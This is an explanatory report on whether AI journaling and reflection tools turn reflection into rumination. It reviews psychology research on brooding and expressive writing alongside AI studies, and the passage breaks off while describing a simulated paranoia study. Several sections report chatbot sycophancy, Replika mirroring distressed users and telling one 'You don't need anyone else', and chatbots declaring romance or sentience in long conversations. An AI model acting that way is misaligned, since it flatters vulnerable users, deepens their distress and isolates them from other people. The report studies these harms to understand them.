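# Risks of Prolonged Self-Reflection with AI for Vulnerable Users and Patients

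## What is AI-mediated self-reflection, and what is the worry about it?

AI-mediated self-reflection means examining one's own feelings, past or plans with an AI system that asks or answers questions, or summarises or rewrites what the user writes. A typical user writes a few lines on a phone each night about a bad day. One night the entry is about a manager who criticised the user's report in front of colleagues, and the app asks what bothered the user most about that. The user answers, the app asks another question, and after ten minutes the entry is longer and more personal than the user intended. No other person reads it. When the writing takes the form of a diary, the practice is called AI journaling. Static journaling, on paper or in a form with fixed questions, gives no reply, so it is the natural comparison for research on AI journaling.

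The worry is that for some people, or after enough evenings, the AI's questions prolong the distress of a bad day. In *NoRe*, a study of an app that turns diary entries into music, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) warned that sustained self-reflection could sometimes worsen distress and pessimism, especially without human oversight. They thought the risk might be greater for vulnerable people and in clinical use. By contrast, *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026), a study of messages that people write and never send, cites earlier work as evidence that journaling chatbots can keep people out of a cycle of rumination.

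### What the systems do

These systems differ mainly in how much the AI adds to what the user writes. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI tools that help people track and reflect on their emotions. Thirteen of the tools supported journaling and nine were chatbots. The others included coaching programs, smart mirrors, robots and virtual-reality scenes.

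When the AI's role is small, it only supplies a prompt and the user writes alone, much as with a printed question. MindScape, a journaling app for students, writes its prompts from phone data such as sleep and location. MindFeed draws its prompts from the user's old social media posts.

Other systems ask follow-up questions. ExploreSelf generates new questions from what the user has just written about a personal difficulty. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits a career-reflection agent that took people through four activities in conversation, while a comparison group answered a fixed sequence of questions on the same activities. A fixed sequence ends after its last question, but a system that can always produce another question has no built-in end unless its designer adds one.

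Co-writing systems add text to the entry itself. DiaryMate offers text that the user can adopt, and some tools suggest a kinder interpretation of an event, a technique psychologists call cognitive reframing. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examines how users perceive such rewriting. Its participants first write about a recent stressful experience for 10 to 15 minutes. Their instructions are adapted from expressive writing, a research procedure in which people write about upsetting events in short sessions. AutoJournaling goes furthest by drafting the day's entry from a continuous stream of phone screenshots and inferring the user's feelings from them.

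Other tools connect multiple entries. Augmentiary comments on a new entry and links it to past ones, and RemiGraph arranges records of daily life into a map of connected memories. A summary across entries might show that feeling ignored at work came up in nine out of twelve. The AI drew that conclusion, and the user may give it more weight than any single bad evening deserved.

Finally, some systems speak as another version of the user. In *Future You* (2025), participants interacted for about seven minutes with an AI-generated version of themselves about 30 years older, using text, voice or an animated avatar. The paper opens with the question of whether meeting a future self would motivate people or make them anxious about where their lives are heading. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes "self-clones", chatbots that imitate the user and can also play a younger self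 or an inner critic.

One product can do several of these things, and a general chatbot can do nearly all of them in an evening. Many people use ChatGPT as a diary or confidant without a journaling app. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise et al., 2026) describes an analysis of Reddit discussions in which users called ChatGPT a safe, non-judgemental source of emotional and practical support. In the same posts, users worried about inaccurate advice and about ChatGPT agreeing with them too readily. The designer of a dedicated app decides what the AI should ask and when it should stop, but a general chatbot leaves those choices largely to the user, who may be in no state to make them.

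A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, then trained further to give useful replies. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might include instructions to ask one open question at a time and avoid giving advice. The model usually follows these instructions, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Stored memory* is text that the app saves from earlier sessions and feeds back to the model later, often as a summary, so something the user wrote during a bad week in March can shape a question in June. Without stored memory, the model starts each conversation with no information about the user. Memory may also change how people feel about confiding. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which users felt less judged by a chatbot that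 presented itself as unable to remember them.

### Reflection, rumination and their neighbours

Suppose the user with the critical manager realizes that the remark hurt because an earlier request for help had gone unanswered, decides to raise this on Monday, and closes the app. Reflection like this is useful because it produces a new understanding or a decision and then ends.

Rumination is repetitive, passive dwelling on distress and its causes without moving towards a solution. A user might spend an evening replaying a bad meeting and asking why this always happens, without getting any closer to an answer. Brooding is the self-critical part of rumination ("what is wrong with me?") and the part most closely tied to later depression. Both can look like self-examination, and the person may believe that an answer is close. They differ from reflection because they don't lead anywhere, which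 is why the system in *Breaking Negative Cycles* (2026), a 15-day study, aims to move users from reflection to action.

Distress is a current or recent state of feeling anxious, low or overwhelmed. Pessimism is a settled expectation that one's future will go badly. A person can be distressed after a bereavement without being pessimistic, and a cheerful person can be sure that their career is over. Rumination is something a person does, and it can contribute to either distress or pessimism.

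Over-introspection is self-examination carried to the point where it increases regret, self-criticism or distress. The definition depends on the result, so if two people wrote the same journal entry and one felt relieved afterward while the other was full of self-blame, only the second would have over-introspected. Identifying it therefore requires measuring how the user felt before and after, because a transcript alone is not enough.

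### Where "over-introspection and regret" comes from

"Over-introspection and regret" is a heading in *AI-Mediated Self* (October 2026), a scoping review of research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and experience computer systems. A scoping review maps what a field has studied and does not pool results into an estimate of an effect.

The reviewers searched twelve conference series and three journals for work published up to 10 July 2025 that combined AI with terms such as "self", "identity" and "agency". They found 325 records and discarded 45 as duplicate, incomplete or unobtainable, and 37 more based on their titles. Two reviewers independently read the remaining 243 abstracts and excluded 141, leaving 102 papers. One reviewer read and coded all of them, and the team of three met weekly for eleven weeks to debate the categories. They did not calculate how often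 independent coders would have agreed.

*AI-Mediated Self* sorts the field's concerns into four domains. One of them, on confidence, reflection and meaning-making, includes 48 papers. Not all of these report rumination, as the domain also covers misplaced confidence and AI simulations of the dead. Under "over-introspection and regret", the paper states that AI-supported introspection can amplify regret, reinforce negative self-views and turn reflection into rumination, and it cites two papers for this.

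*Mirror to Companion* (2025), by Huang, Kim and Yoon, studied self-clones using story completion, in which people continue a fictional scenario. Some participants feared that seeing the lives they might have led would make them feel more regret or self-blame. These fears are evidence of what people expect from such a product, but they don't show that using one harmed anyone.

The other is *NoRe*. Fifteen Korean-speaking students who already kept diaries used the app for a week and wrote 50 entries, with no control group. On average, they rated its help with regulating their emotions at 5.56 out of 7. The warning about distress, pessimism and over-introspection comes from the paper's closing discussion of ethics, not from its results. One participant described ruminating on negative emotions while writing, then being calmed by the AI-generated music. One recollection is weak evidence, but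 if anything it suggests that the AI didn't cause the rumination.

Park and colleagues cite two older works for this warning, neither of them about AI. Van Woerkom's *Critical Reflection as a Rationalistic Ideal* (2010) appeared in an adult education journal. *Is self-reflection dangerous?* (Lengelle, Luken and Meijers, 2016) is about career learning, where teachers treat reflection as a key skill. It argues that reflection is generally beneficial but becomes a risk when it results in rumination. Extending that concern to AI is reasonable, but it is an inference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the risks they report mainly from the discussion sections of papers, and that they leave claims about cause and effect to the underlying studies. They also searched only human-computer interaction venues, so their 102 papers don't include trials published in psychology and medical journals.

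The case for reassurance has a similar weakness. *The Words That Can't Be Shared* cites DiaryMate as one of the systems that keep people from ruminating, while Cox and colleagues cite it for the finding that users may rely too heavily on the model's emotional wording.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say reflecting with AI is harmful may mean any of three things. The mildest is that it can feel bad for a while. This is almost certainly true, since an exercise that asks people to explore their deepest feelings about a stressful event will upset some of them. The upset may pass by the next morning, and may even be part of why the exercise helps.

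A stronger claim is that the practice leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been. To test it, researchers need a comparison group, a measurement taken some time after the session, and an outcome that clearly counts as worse. In the career-reflection trial by Soh and colleagues, people who talked with the AI agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans than people who answered fixed questions. This outcome doesn't clearly count as worse, because it could reflect either harmful doubt or sensible reconsideration of a bad plan.

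The most serious claim is that AI-mediated self-reflection can endanger some users, for instance by deepening a depression or delaying treatment. A trial's average result can hide this harm. If 99 people feel slightly better and one gets much worse, the average can still show a benefit. People can also be at risk without feeling worse. *AI-Mediated Self* describes a study of health self-examination in which an encouraging chatbot raised people's confidence, and some of them overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and put off seeking medical help.

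Research so far is poorly suited to detecting such cases, so the absence of reported disasters is only weak evidence of safety. Of the 45 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 32 recruited from the general, non-clinical population and only one focused on adolescents. Twenty-seven had 25 participants or fewer, and 17 lasted less than a week.

### How to read effect sizes

Studies measure mood and distress on different questionnaires, so researchers often convert their results to a common scale. The usual measure for comparing two groups is *d*, the standardised mean difference:

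*d* = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores on a distress questionnaire have a standard deviation of 5 points, and AI users end 1 point higher than people who wrote alone, *d* is 0.2. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. At 0.2, the two groups' scores overlap heavily. About 58% of the AI users would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The sign depends on which group comes first and on whether a high score is good or bad, so readers need to check it each time.

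The other common measure is β, the standardised regression coefficient, which describes how two quantities move together. Suppose a study reports β = 0.10 between daily minutes with a chatbot and loneliness. A person whose use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.1 standard deviations higher on loneliness than someone with average use who matches them on the other variables in the analysis. Unless the researchers assigned the amount of use at random, they cannot tell from β whether the chatbot made people lonely or lonely people used the chatbot more.

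With 15 people in each of two groups, the margin of error around *d* is roughly 0.7 in either direction, so a trial of that size could not reliably distinguish a true effect of 0.2 from no effect. A trial needs nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual statistical threshold.

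## When does reflecting or writing about oneself make people feel worse?

Psychologists were studying harmful self-focus long before people used chatbots for journaling. Much of their work starts from response styles theory, which Susan Nolen-Hoeksema developed from the late 1980s to explain why some low moods pass quickly and others deepen into depression. She proposed that a lot depends on what people do when they feel low. Some distract themselves, perhaps by seeing a friend, and their mood lifts enough for them to deal with whatever caused it, while others ruminate, which prolongs the mood. Typical ruminative thoughts include "I just can't get going" and "What if I can't muster the energy to go to work tomorrow?" (Lyubomirsky and Tkach, 2004).

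*Making “Joy Pie” to Stay Joyful*, a study of self-care among college students, summarises three ways in which Nolen-Hoeksema thought rumination prolonged a low mood. First, a low mood brings sad memories and gloomy thoughts to mind, and people who dwell on the mood use those thoughts to interpret their present situation, which makes them feel worse. Second, their thinking becomes more pessimistic, so they get worse at solving problems. Third, they put off practical tasks, and their circumstances become more stressful.

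### Eight minutes of rumination

In the standard experiment, participants spend eight minutes concentrating on a list of sentences. In the rumination group, the sentences direct attention to the self ("Think about the way you feel inside"). In the distraction group, they describe unrelated scenes, such as a fire burning round a log.

Among people already in a low mood, those who ruminated ended up feeling worse than those who distracted themselves, according to the review *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought* (Watkins, 2008). Those who ruminated also recalled more negative memories, thought more negatively about the future and did worse at solving social problems. Studies of depressed patients found the same pattern.

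People who were not in a low mood showed no such harm. Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) suggest that this is because the sentences are not negative in themselves, so someone who feels fine may have nothing negative to dwell on. Whether the same question about a person's feelings does harm could therefore depend on their mood at the time.

Many of these experiments lacked a group that did neither task, so the difference between the groups could mean that rumination hurts, that distraction helps, or both. Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) are careful to say that rumination increases or maintains a depressed mood while distraction relieves it. A better comparison is hard to design, because depressed people asked to do nothing may ruminate anyway. However, Watkins points out that some experiments on worry did include a group with no task, and people who worried still ended up in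 a worse mood than that group.

Studies of daily life have found similar results. In one that Watkins co-wrote, participants wore a watch that beeped at random times, and they recorded their thoughts and mood at each beep. Those who were dwelling on themselves at one beep tended to feel worse at the next, about 90 minutes later, even after the researchers accounted for their mood at the earlier beep. Over months and years, people who habitually ruminate are more likely to develop major depression. But many of the longer studies did not account for past episodes of depression, which could both leave a person prone to ruminate and raise the risk of another episode.

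### Brooding and reflection

The questionnaire used in much of this research asks people what they do when they feel sad. Some of its 22 items, such as "Think about how sad you feel", closely resemble items on depression questionnaires, so a link between the two scores might mean only that people answered similar questions twice.

In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) removed the 12 items that overlapped with depression and analysed the other ten, which fell into two groups of five. They called one group brooding. It includes "Why can't I handle things better?" and "Why do I have problems other people don't have?" They called the other reflection, or reflective pondering, meaning a deliberate turn inward to work on a problem. One reflection item, "Write down what you are thinking and analyze it," is a fair description of keeping a diary.

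Researchers interviewed 1,328 randomly selected adults in California, and 1,131 of them again a year later. Brooding predicted more depression at the second interview (β = 0.16), after accounting for depression and reflection at the first. Reflection predicted slightly less (β = −0.06). The difference linked to brooding was small, since a person one standard deviation above average on brooding would score roughly two-thirds of a point higher on the 39-point depression questionnaire a year later.

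The evidence that reflection protects people is even weaker. Reflection by itself was associated with slightly more depression, both at the time and a year later. It predicted less depression only when the analysis also accounted for brooding and earlier depression. Treynor and colleagues thought reflection might feel bad at first but help later, perhaps by leading people to solve their problems. The brooding and reflection items may also not form separate groups in people who are currently depressed, so the distinction could be least reliable for patients.

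Treynor and colleagues found that people who felt less control over important events in their lives tended to brood more (r = −0.26 between sense of control and brooding). Sense of control had no clear relationship with reflection.

Trapnell and Campbell had proposed a similar split in 1999 to explain what they called the self-absorption paradox. People who pay a lot of attention to their own thoughts and feelings tend to know themselves better, which ought to help them, yet they also tend to be more distressed. They argued that existing questionnaires had combined two motives for self-examination. They used *rumination* for self-focus driven by threat, loss or injustice, and *reflection* for self-focus driven by curiosity. Someone high on reflection would agree with the statement "I love analyzing why I do things."

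The word "reflection" therefore means different things in the two papers. Trapnell and Campbell meant an enjoyable, lasting interest in oneself, while Treynor and colleagues meant something people do when they feel sad. A diary app could attract both curious people and people in distress, and a study that recruits mainly curious people may provide little evidence about those in distress.

### "Why me?" and "What happened?"

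Watkins asked more broadly why thinking repeatedly about a problem helps in some cases and harms in others. Going over a traumatic event sometimes helps people recover, and worrying about breast cancer makes women slightly more likely to attend screening. Watkins concluded that the result depends on whether the thoughts are positive or negative, on the person's mood, beliefs and circumstances, and on whether the thinking is abstract or concrete.

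Abstract thinking deals with causes, meanings and implications. Concrete thinking deals with what happened, how it unfolded and what to do about it. The person whose manager criticised their report in front of colleagues could write an abstract entry:

> Why does this always happen to me? Other people can take criticism. Maybe I'm just not cut out for this job and now everyone can see it. What's wrong with me that I'm still upset about it at ten at night?

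The same person could write a concrete one:

> She said in front of the whole team that the summary was too long. My face went hot and I missed the next few minutes. I'd asked her on Tuesday how long it should be, but she didn't reply. On Monday I'll ask for ten minutes with her and bring a one-page version.

Both entries describe the same unpleasant event, and neither presents it in a positive light. In the abstract entry, the writer judges their whole character by a single remark, while in the concrete entry, the writer describes a problem small enough to act on.

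In an experiment that Watkins published in 2004, participants failed at a task and then wrote about the failure, answering either abstract questions such as "Why did you feel this way?" or concrete ones such as "How did you feel moment-by-moment?" Among those who wrote abstractly, people with a stronger tendency to dwell on setbacks were in a worse mood 12 hours later, but the tendency made no such difference among those who wrote concretely. This is close to a test of journaling prompts, and it suggests that their wording matters most for people who are already inclined to ruminate.

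Watkins and colleagues also asked depressed patients to focus on their feelings and symptoms. They told some to think about the causes, meanings and consequences of these, and others to attend to the experience itself. The second group made fewer sweeping judgements such as "I am worthless", solved social problems better and recalled more specific memories. This difference is hard to explain with response styles theory, since both groups focused on their symptoms.

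Watkins also drew on control theory, which treats repeated thinking as a response to a gap between where a person is and where they want to be. The thinking continues until the person reaches the goal or gives it up, and it becomes harmful when they can do neither. A person can answer "How do I make the summary shorter?", but they could write about "How do I become someone nobody criticises?" every night for a year without finding an answer.

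Regret works in a similar way. In a 2006 experiment by Markman and Miller, students imagined how a recent academic disappointment could have gone better. Those with mild to moderate depressive symptoms tended to think of specific things they could have done, while those with severe symptoms more often blamed their own character and got less relief from the exercise. A specific regret, such as not having started earlier, can help a person do better next time because it gives them more to act on than a wish to be less lazy.

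### Looking at oneself from a distance

Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk offer a different account, in which the harm comes from the perspective people take when they ask "why," rather than from the question itself. In their experiments, people recalled an upsetting event and tried to understand why they had felt as they did. Some relived it through their own eyes, while others imagined watching it from a distance, as an observer would. The people who took the distant view, which Kross and Ayduk call self-distancing, generally reported less distress. They spent less time retelling the event and more time reinterpreting it. Writing about oneself in the third person, or by name, is one way to create that distance.

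Self-distancing may not work as well in writing. Giovanetti, Revord and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Distancing May Be Harmful*, found that third-person writing increased depressive symptoms compared with both ordinary expressive writing and no writing. This experiment is more relevant to diaries than those in which people only imagine a scene. One possible explanation is that people with a low opinion of themselves may still dislike the person they see when they take an observer's view. Until researchers know who benefits, an app that has every user write in the third person would risk making some of them feel worse.

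### Expressive writing

Expressive writing is the closest thing to journaling that researchers have tested in many randomised trials. Participants usually write about upsetting experiences for 15 to 20 minutes a day on three or four consecutive days. Researchers ask them to let go and explore their deepest thoughts and feelings without worrying about spelling or grammar, and nobody replies to what they write. A control group writes for the same time about something neutral, such as how they spent the past two weeks.

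Expressive writing has a modest average benefit. Joshua Smyth's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 13 studies of health and well-being and estimated an effect of *d* = 0.47. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis pooled 146 studies and found a much smaller effect, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.15, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* cites a later meta-analysis that found no significant long-term effect on depressive symptoms, although studies with more sessions and more specific topics had larger effects.

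People often feel worse immediately after writing about a difficult experience. *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* cites studies in which negative mood rose and positive mood fell right after writing. According to *Expressive Writing*, a review of the method, many participants cry or feel deeply upset, but the overwhelming majority call the experience valuable and meaningful. In *Feasibility and acceptability of expressive writing with postpartum women*, a randomised trial, new mothers rated expressive writing as both more positive and more negative than neutral writing.

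Smyth found that this immediate distress was unrelated to people's later health. An app that measures mood only at the end of each session could therefore record a normal reaction as harm, or miss harm that appears months later.

### When writing slows recovery

Some people feel worse after reflecting or writing about themselves. In *Expressive writing can impede emotional recovery following marital separation* (2013), David Sbarra and colleagues randomly assigned 90 recently separated adults to one of three tasks: traditional expressive writing, expressive writing that told their separation as a story, or neutral writing. The researchers expected the story version to help most.

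Among people who were actively searching for meaning in their separation, those who did either kind of expressive writing reported worse emotional outcomes up to nine months later than those who did neutral writing. Those who did neutral writing were the least distressed people in the neutral group. The University of Arizona's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some, UA Study Finds* describes the people searching for meaning as "high ruminators", who tended to brood over the circumstances of the separation in search of answers.

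Random assignment makes this better evidence of harm than a survey would be. But the groups were small, with about 30 people per task even before they were split into high and low ruminators, and the researchers had predicted a different result.

Two studies of college students seem to contradict it. *Expressive Writing Buffers Against Maladaptive Rumination*, by Sloan and colleagues (2008), followed 69 students from the start of their first semester. Two, four and six months later, among those who did expressive writing, students who brooded more reported fewer depressive symptoms than those who brooded less.

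Gortner, Rude and Pennebaker (2006), in *Benefits of Expressive Writing in Lowering Rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, studied students who had been depressed in the past but were not currently depressed, and analysed results for 90 of them. After six months, expressive writing had no overall effect on depression. It helped only the students who usually kept their emotions to themselves. In that half of the sample, those who had done expressive writing scored 4.46 on a depression questionnaire, against 6.25 for those who had done neutral writing. A fall in brooding seemed to account for much of the benefit. The study is sometimes taken to show that brooders benefit, but it did not show that people who brooded more at the start gained more.

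The students who expressed their emotions freely showed the opposite pattern, scoring 7.00 after expressive writing and 4.21 after neutral writing. That gap could easily be chance, because only 14 of them had done the neutral task and the expressive group had scored slightly higher at the start, but it gives no reason to think writing helped them. One participant said she always talked to her friends, which to her was "the equivalent of writing".

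This suggests that the studies may disagree because writing helps people who have been avoiding a subject but does little for people who already think or talk about it constantly. For example, 20 minutes of writing gives a reserved student a first chance to describe an old loss, but a separated person who has spent weeks asking why the marriage ended may only spend another 20 minutes on the same question.

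Timing could matter too. Gortner and colleagues excluded anyone who was currently depressed, while many of the separated adults were probably still in the middle of the crisis. Given the results of the eight-minute experiments, self-focus should do more harm to people who already feel low.

The neutral task may also have been useful in itself. In the study by Gortner and colleagues, people doing this task gave a detailed, objective account of how they had spent their time. If the separated adults did something similar, they were practising concrete thinking about daily life, which may have been what the ruminators among them needed.

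Another possibility is that writing helps if the person reaches some kind of ending. The Association for Psychological Science's *It was a dark and stormy divorce* suggests that a long search for meaning makes people feel worse if they don't find any. In *Tell me a story*, Bourassa, Manvelian and colleagues (2017) returned to the separated adults to examine whether creating a narrative explained the link between being overinvolved in the separation and being distressed.

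No experiment has tested these explanations against each other, and some of the disagreement may be noise because the samples are so small. The first explanation seems the most useful for judging a diary tool, because users could ask themselves before starting whether they have been avoiding the topic or can't stop thinking about it.

### Tracking mood in depression

Many diary apps also ask users to rate their mood, sometimes several times a day. *The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression* (Astill Wright, Majid and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how people with depression experience this. A search of eight databases found 14 qualitative studies with 457 participants in total, mostly based on interviews and focus groups. In seven studies, participants had used the tools over 3 to 12 months, and in six they discussed tools they had not used. The review combined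 the themes of these studies and did not calculate an average effect.

Eleven of the 14 papers had information on negative effects, and in all 11 some participants described worse mood or anxiety. The other three had not explored the question. Two papers reported worry or rumination about low mood. These figures count papers, so they can't show what share of users felt worse.

Some participants felt foreboding when the tool warned them of a possible dip, and feared the warning would cause it. Others stopped answering when they felt low, then felt guilty for stopping. For some, a questionnaire interrupted a good mood by reminding them of their illness. One person felt fairly well until the results indicated a much worse mood, which made them doubt their ability to judge their own state. This doubt then worsened their mood.

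Many participants also found monitoring helpful. They noticed what affected their mood, changed their habits or had more to discuss in therapy. Astill Wright and colleagues suggest that monitoring may help more when it has a clear purpose, such as supporting therapy, than when people do it alone.

Some research has found evidence of temporary but not lasting distress, and quantitative studies have not shown that mood tracking worsens depression in the long term. However, most of those studies don't routinely report negative effects, and it is unclear whether such effects were rare or researchers didn't ask about them.

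## How could an AI system turn reflection into rumination?

An AI system replies to what users write, which nobody did in the expressive writing experiments. Each reply can affect what the user writes next, which then affects the following reply. If a gloomy entry gets a gloomy reply, the exchange could keep a low mood going longer than writing alone would.

In a typical exchange, the user describes something upsetting, and the system restates it, validates the user's feelings and asks for more. In later sessions, the system may draw on stored memory to bring the topic up again, and often nothing prompts the user to stop. Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, usually with simulated users or on topics other than diaries. The idea that the whole sequence produces rumination in real people is still a hypothesis.

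### The user discloses

People also disclose painful things on paper, so the question is whether an AI system changes how much they disclose, or how. In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave 24 university students in South Korea a diary app for ten days, and the students wrote 215 entries. The app suggested up to five sentences at a time, which continued the entry or built on keywords the student had typed. It used a Korean language model comparable to GPT-3, so the study is limited evidence of how current systems write, but it is still one of the most detailed studies of people keeping a diary with an AI system.

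One student wrote "a little more honestly" because they were writing to a machine. Writing more honestly could help someone who has been avoiding a subject, but it could also give someone who already dwells on it another place to do so. The study didn't measure rumination, so it can't show which happened.

Watkins's experiments suggest that disclosure is more likely to feed rumination when it is abstract, and that asking people what happened could interrupt the rumination. However, researchers asked the questions in those experiments, not an AI system.

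### The model restates and validates

Suppose the user whose manager criticised their report writes, "I'm probably not cut out for this job." If the AI system replies, "That sounds humiliating," it validates the feeling. If it replies, "It makes sense that you're wondering whether you belong there," it also supports the user's conclusion, and the user may treat that reply as a second opinion.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of agreement partly to how developers train chatbots. People rate a model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more replies like those that score well. Because people like to hear that they are right, the model can learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when it doesn't help them in the long run.

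Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, measured how often Replika, a companion app, replies this way. They had a language model play nine vulnerable users, including people with depression, anxiety, trauma or eating disorders, and collected 1,674 pairs of messages between these simulated users and Replika. A second model classed 90.9% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring. Only 3.3% redirected the user, and 1.4% refused something or set a boundary. Replika was playing a boyfriend or girlfriend, and most of the scenarios were deliberately risky, so a journaling app might behave differently.

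The classifier found no harmful replies in a scenario about social rumination. But it rated each reply separately, so it could easily miss a series of kind replies that kept someone on the same worry for an hour. In a scenario about a depressed person withdrawing from others, it marked 46.9% of replies as harmful. One of Replika's replies was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." That could feed rumination indirectly by discouraging the person from seeing friends, who might have changed the subject.

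Restating also replaces the user's words with the model's. Some students in the DiaryMate study noticed that they had adopted the tool's emotional wording. One said, "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said." Another felt that their finished entries sometimes read like someone else's story. Students accepted sentences such as "I feel so stupid. I blamed myself and regretted being so emotional." If a mildly annoyed person accepts those sentences, their diary records self-blame.

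The same influence could make an entry more cheerful, and the app also suggested hopeful sentences. Kim and colleagues found from interviews and notes the students made while writing that some students adopted the model's account of their feelings. They did not measure mood, so the study does not show that these students felt worse as a result. They suggest having users check whether a sentence matches what they feel before accepting it, which might interrupt the process.

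### The model asks for more

A program that labels emotions in text classified 39.8% of Replika's replies as mainly curious and 20.7% as mainly caring. Juneja and Lomidze think the curiosity encourages users to elaborate and keep talking.

In the DiaryMate study, students who more often asked the app to continue an entry also wrote longer entries (r = 0.58). The number of AI sentences they accepted had no clear link with length, so the added AI text alone did not explain the longer entries. Reading the suggestions may have prompted students to write more, but those with more to say may have asked for more suggestions.

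A follow-up question can be concrete ("What did you say when she'd finished?") or abstract ("Why do you think criticism affects you so deeply?"), so a longer entry isn't necessarily worse. A system that builds each question from the previous answer may match the user's style of thinking and follow an abstract answer with another abstract question.

Research on delusions offers some evidence for this. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over long conversations with AI. It increased more when the conversation interpreted events, for example by judging whether something was a threat, than when it described experiences. Delusions are very different from everyday rumination, but the result fits Watkins's distinction between abstract and concrete thinking.

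### Stored memory brings the theme back

Stored memory often consists of short notes on earlier conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those notes contain a user's mistake. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality, and they then asked a model a related question. They counted how often the model gave the user's wrong answer when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

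GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when it received the full transcript of the earlier conversation, and on 41.2% when it instead received notes from a memory product called Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to 3.5%. Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the notes tend to keep the user's claims and leave out the assistant's corrections.

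A diary app might make a similar error by saving "feels out of place at work" but not the next message, in which the user remembered that two colleagues had praised the report. A week later, the app asks, "Last time you were feeling out of place at work. How is that now?" The question may help a user who wants to return to the problem, but it could also restart a worry that had faded, much as mood questionnaires interrupted some people's good moods.

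Memory can also help. When the simulated users admitted their mistake, the switching rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Notes that recorded a correct belief led models to correct between 72% and 87% of their wrong answers to moral questions. A diary app that stored "decided to ask for a meeting on Monday" might therefore remind its user of a useful plan. However, these tests did not involve diaries, and a question such as "Am I any good at my job?" has no agreed correct answer.

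Memory affects models differently. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles of the user often made models more agreeable, but not Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it built them poorly. Information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more agreeable either. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) cites research suggesting that long-term memory can encourage users to keep disclosing, which would give the system more to store.

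### Nothing ends the session

A chatbot, unlike a printed worksheet, never runs out of questions. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating chatbot users, lists several things that frustrate them, including conversations that go round in circles, repeated questions, and a chatbot that keeps asking questions after the user has said they need to leave. The list doesn't show how common these complaints are.

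Tests with simulated users can't show what happens when nothing ends a session, because the researchers end each session themselves. Juneja and Lomidze stopped each scenario after 15 turns, and Dohnány and colleagues stopped after 10.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm, an average of more than 20,000 messages per user. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. These messages may have kept people talking, or they may have come up because people talked for so long. Because the users were selected for having reported harm, the logs can't show how often long conversations end badly.

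### A small model of the loop

Some simple arithmetic shows how these steps could add up. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement.

distress next turn = *a* × distress now + *b* × negativity of the reply

negativity of the reply = *c* × distress now

Here *a* is the share of distress that would carry over to the next turn if the reply had no effect. The reply's influence on the user is *b*, and *c* is how closely the reply follows the user's mood. Combining the two lines gives:

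distress next turn = (*a* + *bc*) × distress now

Each turn multiplies distress by *a* + *bc*, so distress fades if this multiplier is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the multiplier reaches 1 when *c* is about 0.67. If the replies are neutral (*c* = 0), the multiplier is 0.8, and 11% of the distress remains after ten turns. With *c* = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.95, and 60% remains after ten turns. With *c* = 1, it is 1.1, and distress grows to 2.6 times its starting level over the same period.

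The last column of the table shows someone whose distress would fade more slowly even without the AI, as it might in a person prone to brooding.

| How the reply relates to the user's mood | *c* | Distress after ten turns if *a* = 0.8 | Distress after ten turns if *a* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counteracts it | −0.5 | 1% | 11% |
| Neutral | 0 | 11% | 60% |
| Partly follows it | 0.5 | 60% | 2.6 times the start |
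| Fully follows it | 1 | 2.6 times the start | 9.3 times the start |

When *c* = 0.5, one user calms down and the other gets steadily worse, although the app treats them identically. Even the user who calms down would have ended up much less distressed with neutral replies. They might still recommend the app, since they felt better at the end than at the beginning.

Real distress doesn't grow ninefold in an evening, because people get tired, get interrupted or lose interest. A user's response to a reply also depends on its content and whether they believe it, so *b* would not stay the same from turn to turn. Researchers would need to estimate all three numbers from real diary sessions before the model could predict anything.

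### Simulated conversations

Dohnány and colleagues tested a similar loop for paranoia. The title of their paper refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, played a user whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another copy played the chatbot. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbots had one of six personas, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions about it. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 30 pairings of paranoia level and persona, and had GPT-4o-mini rate every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

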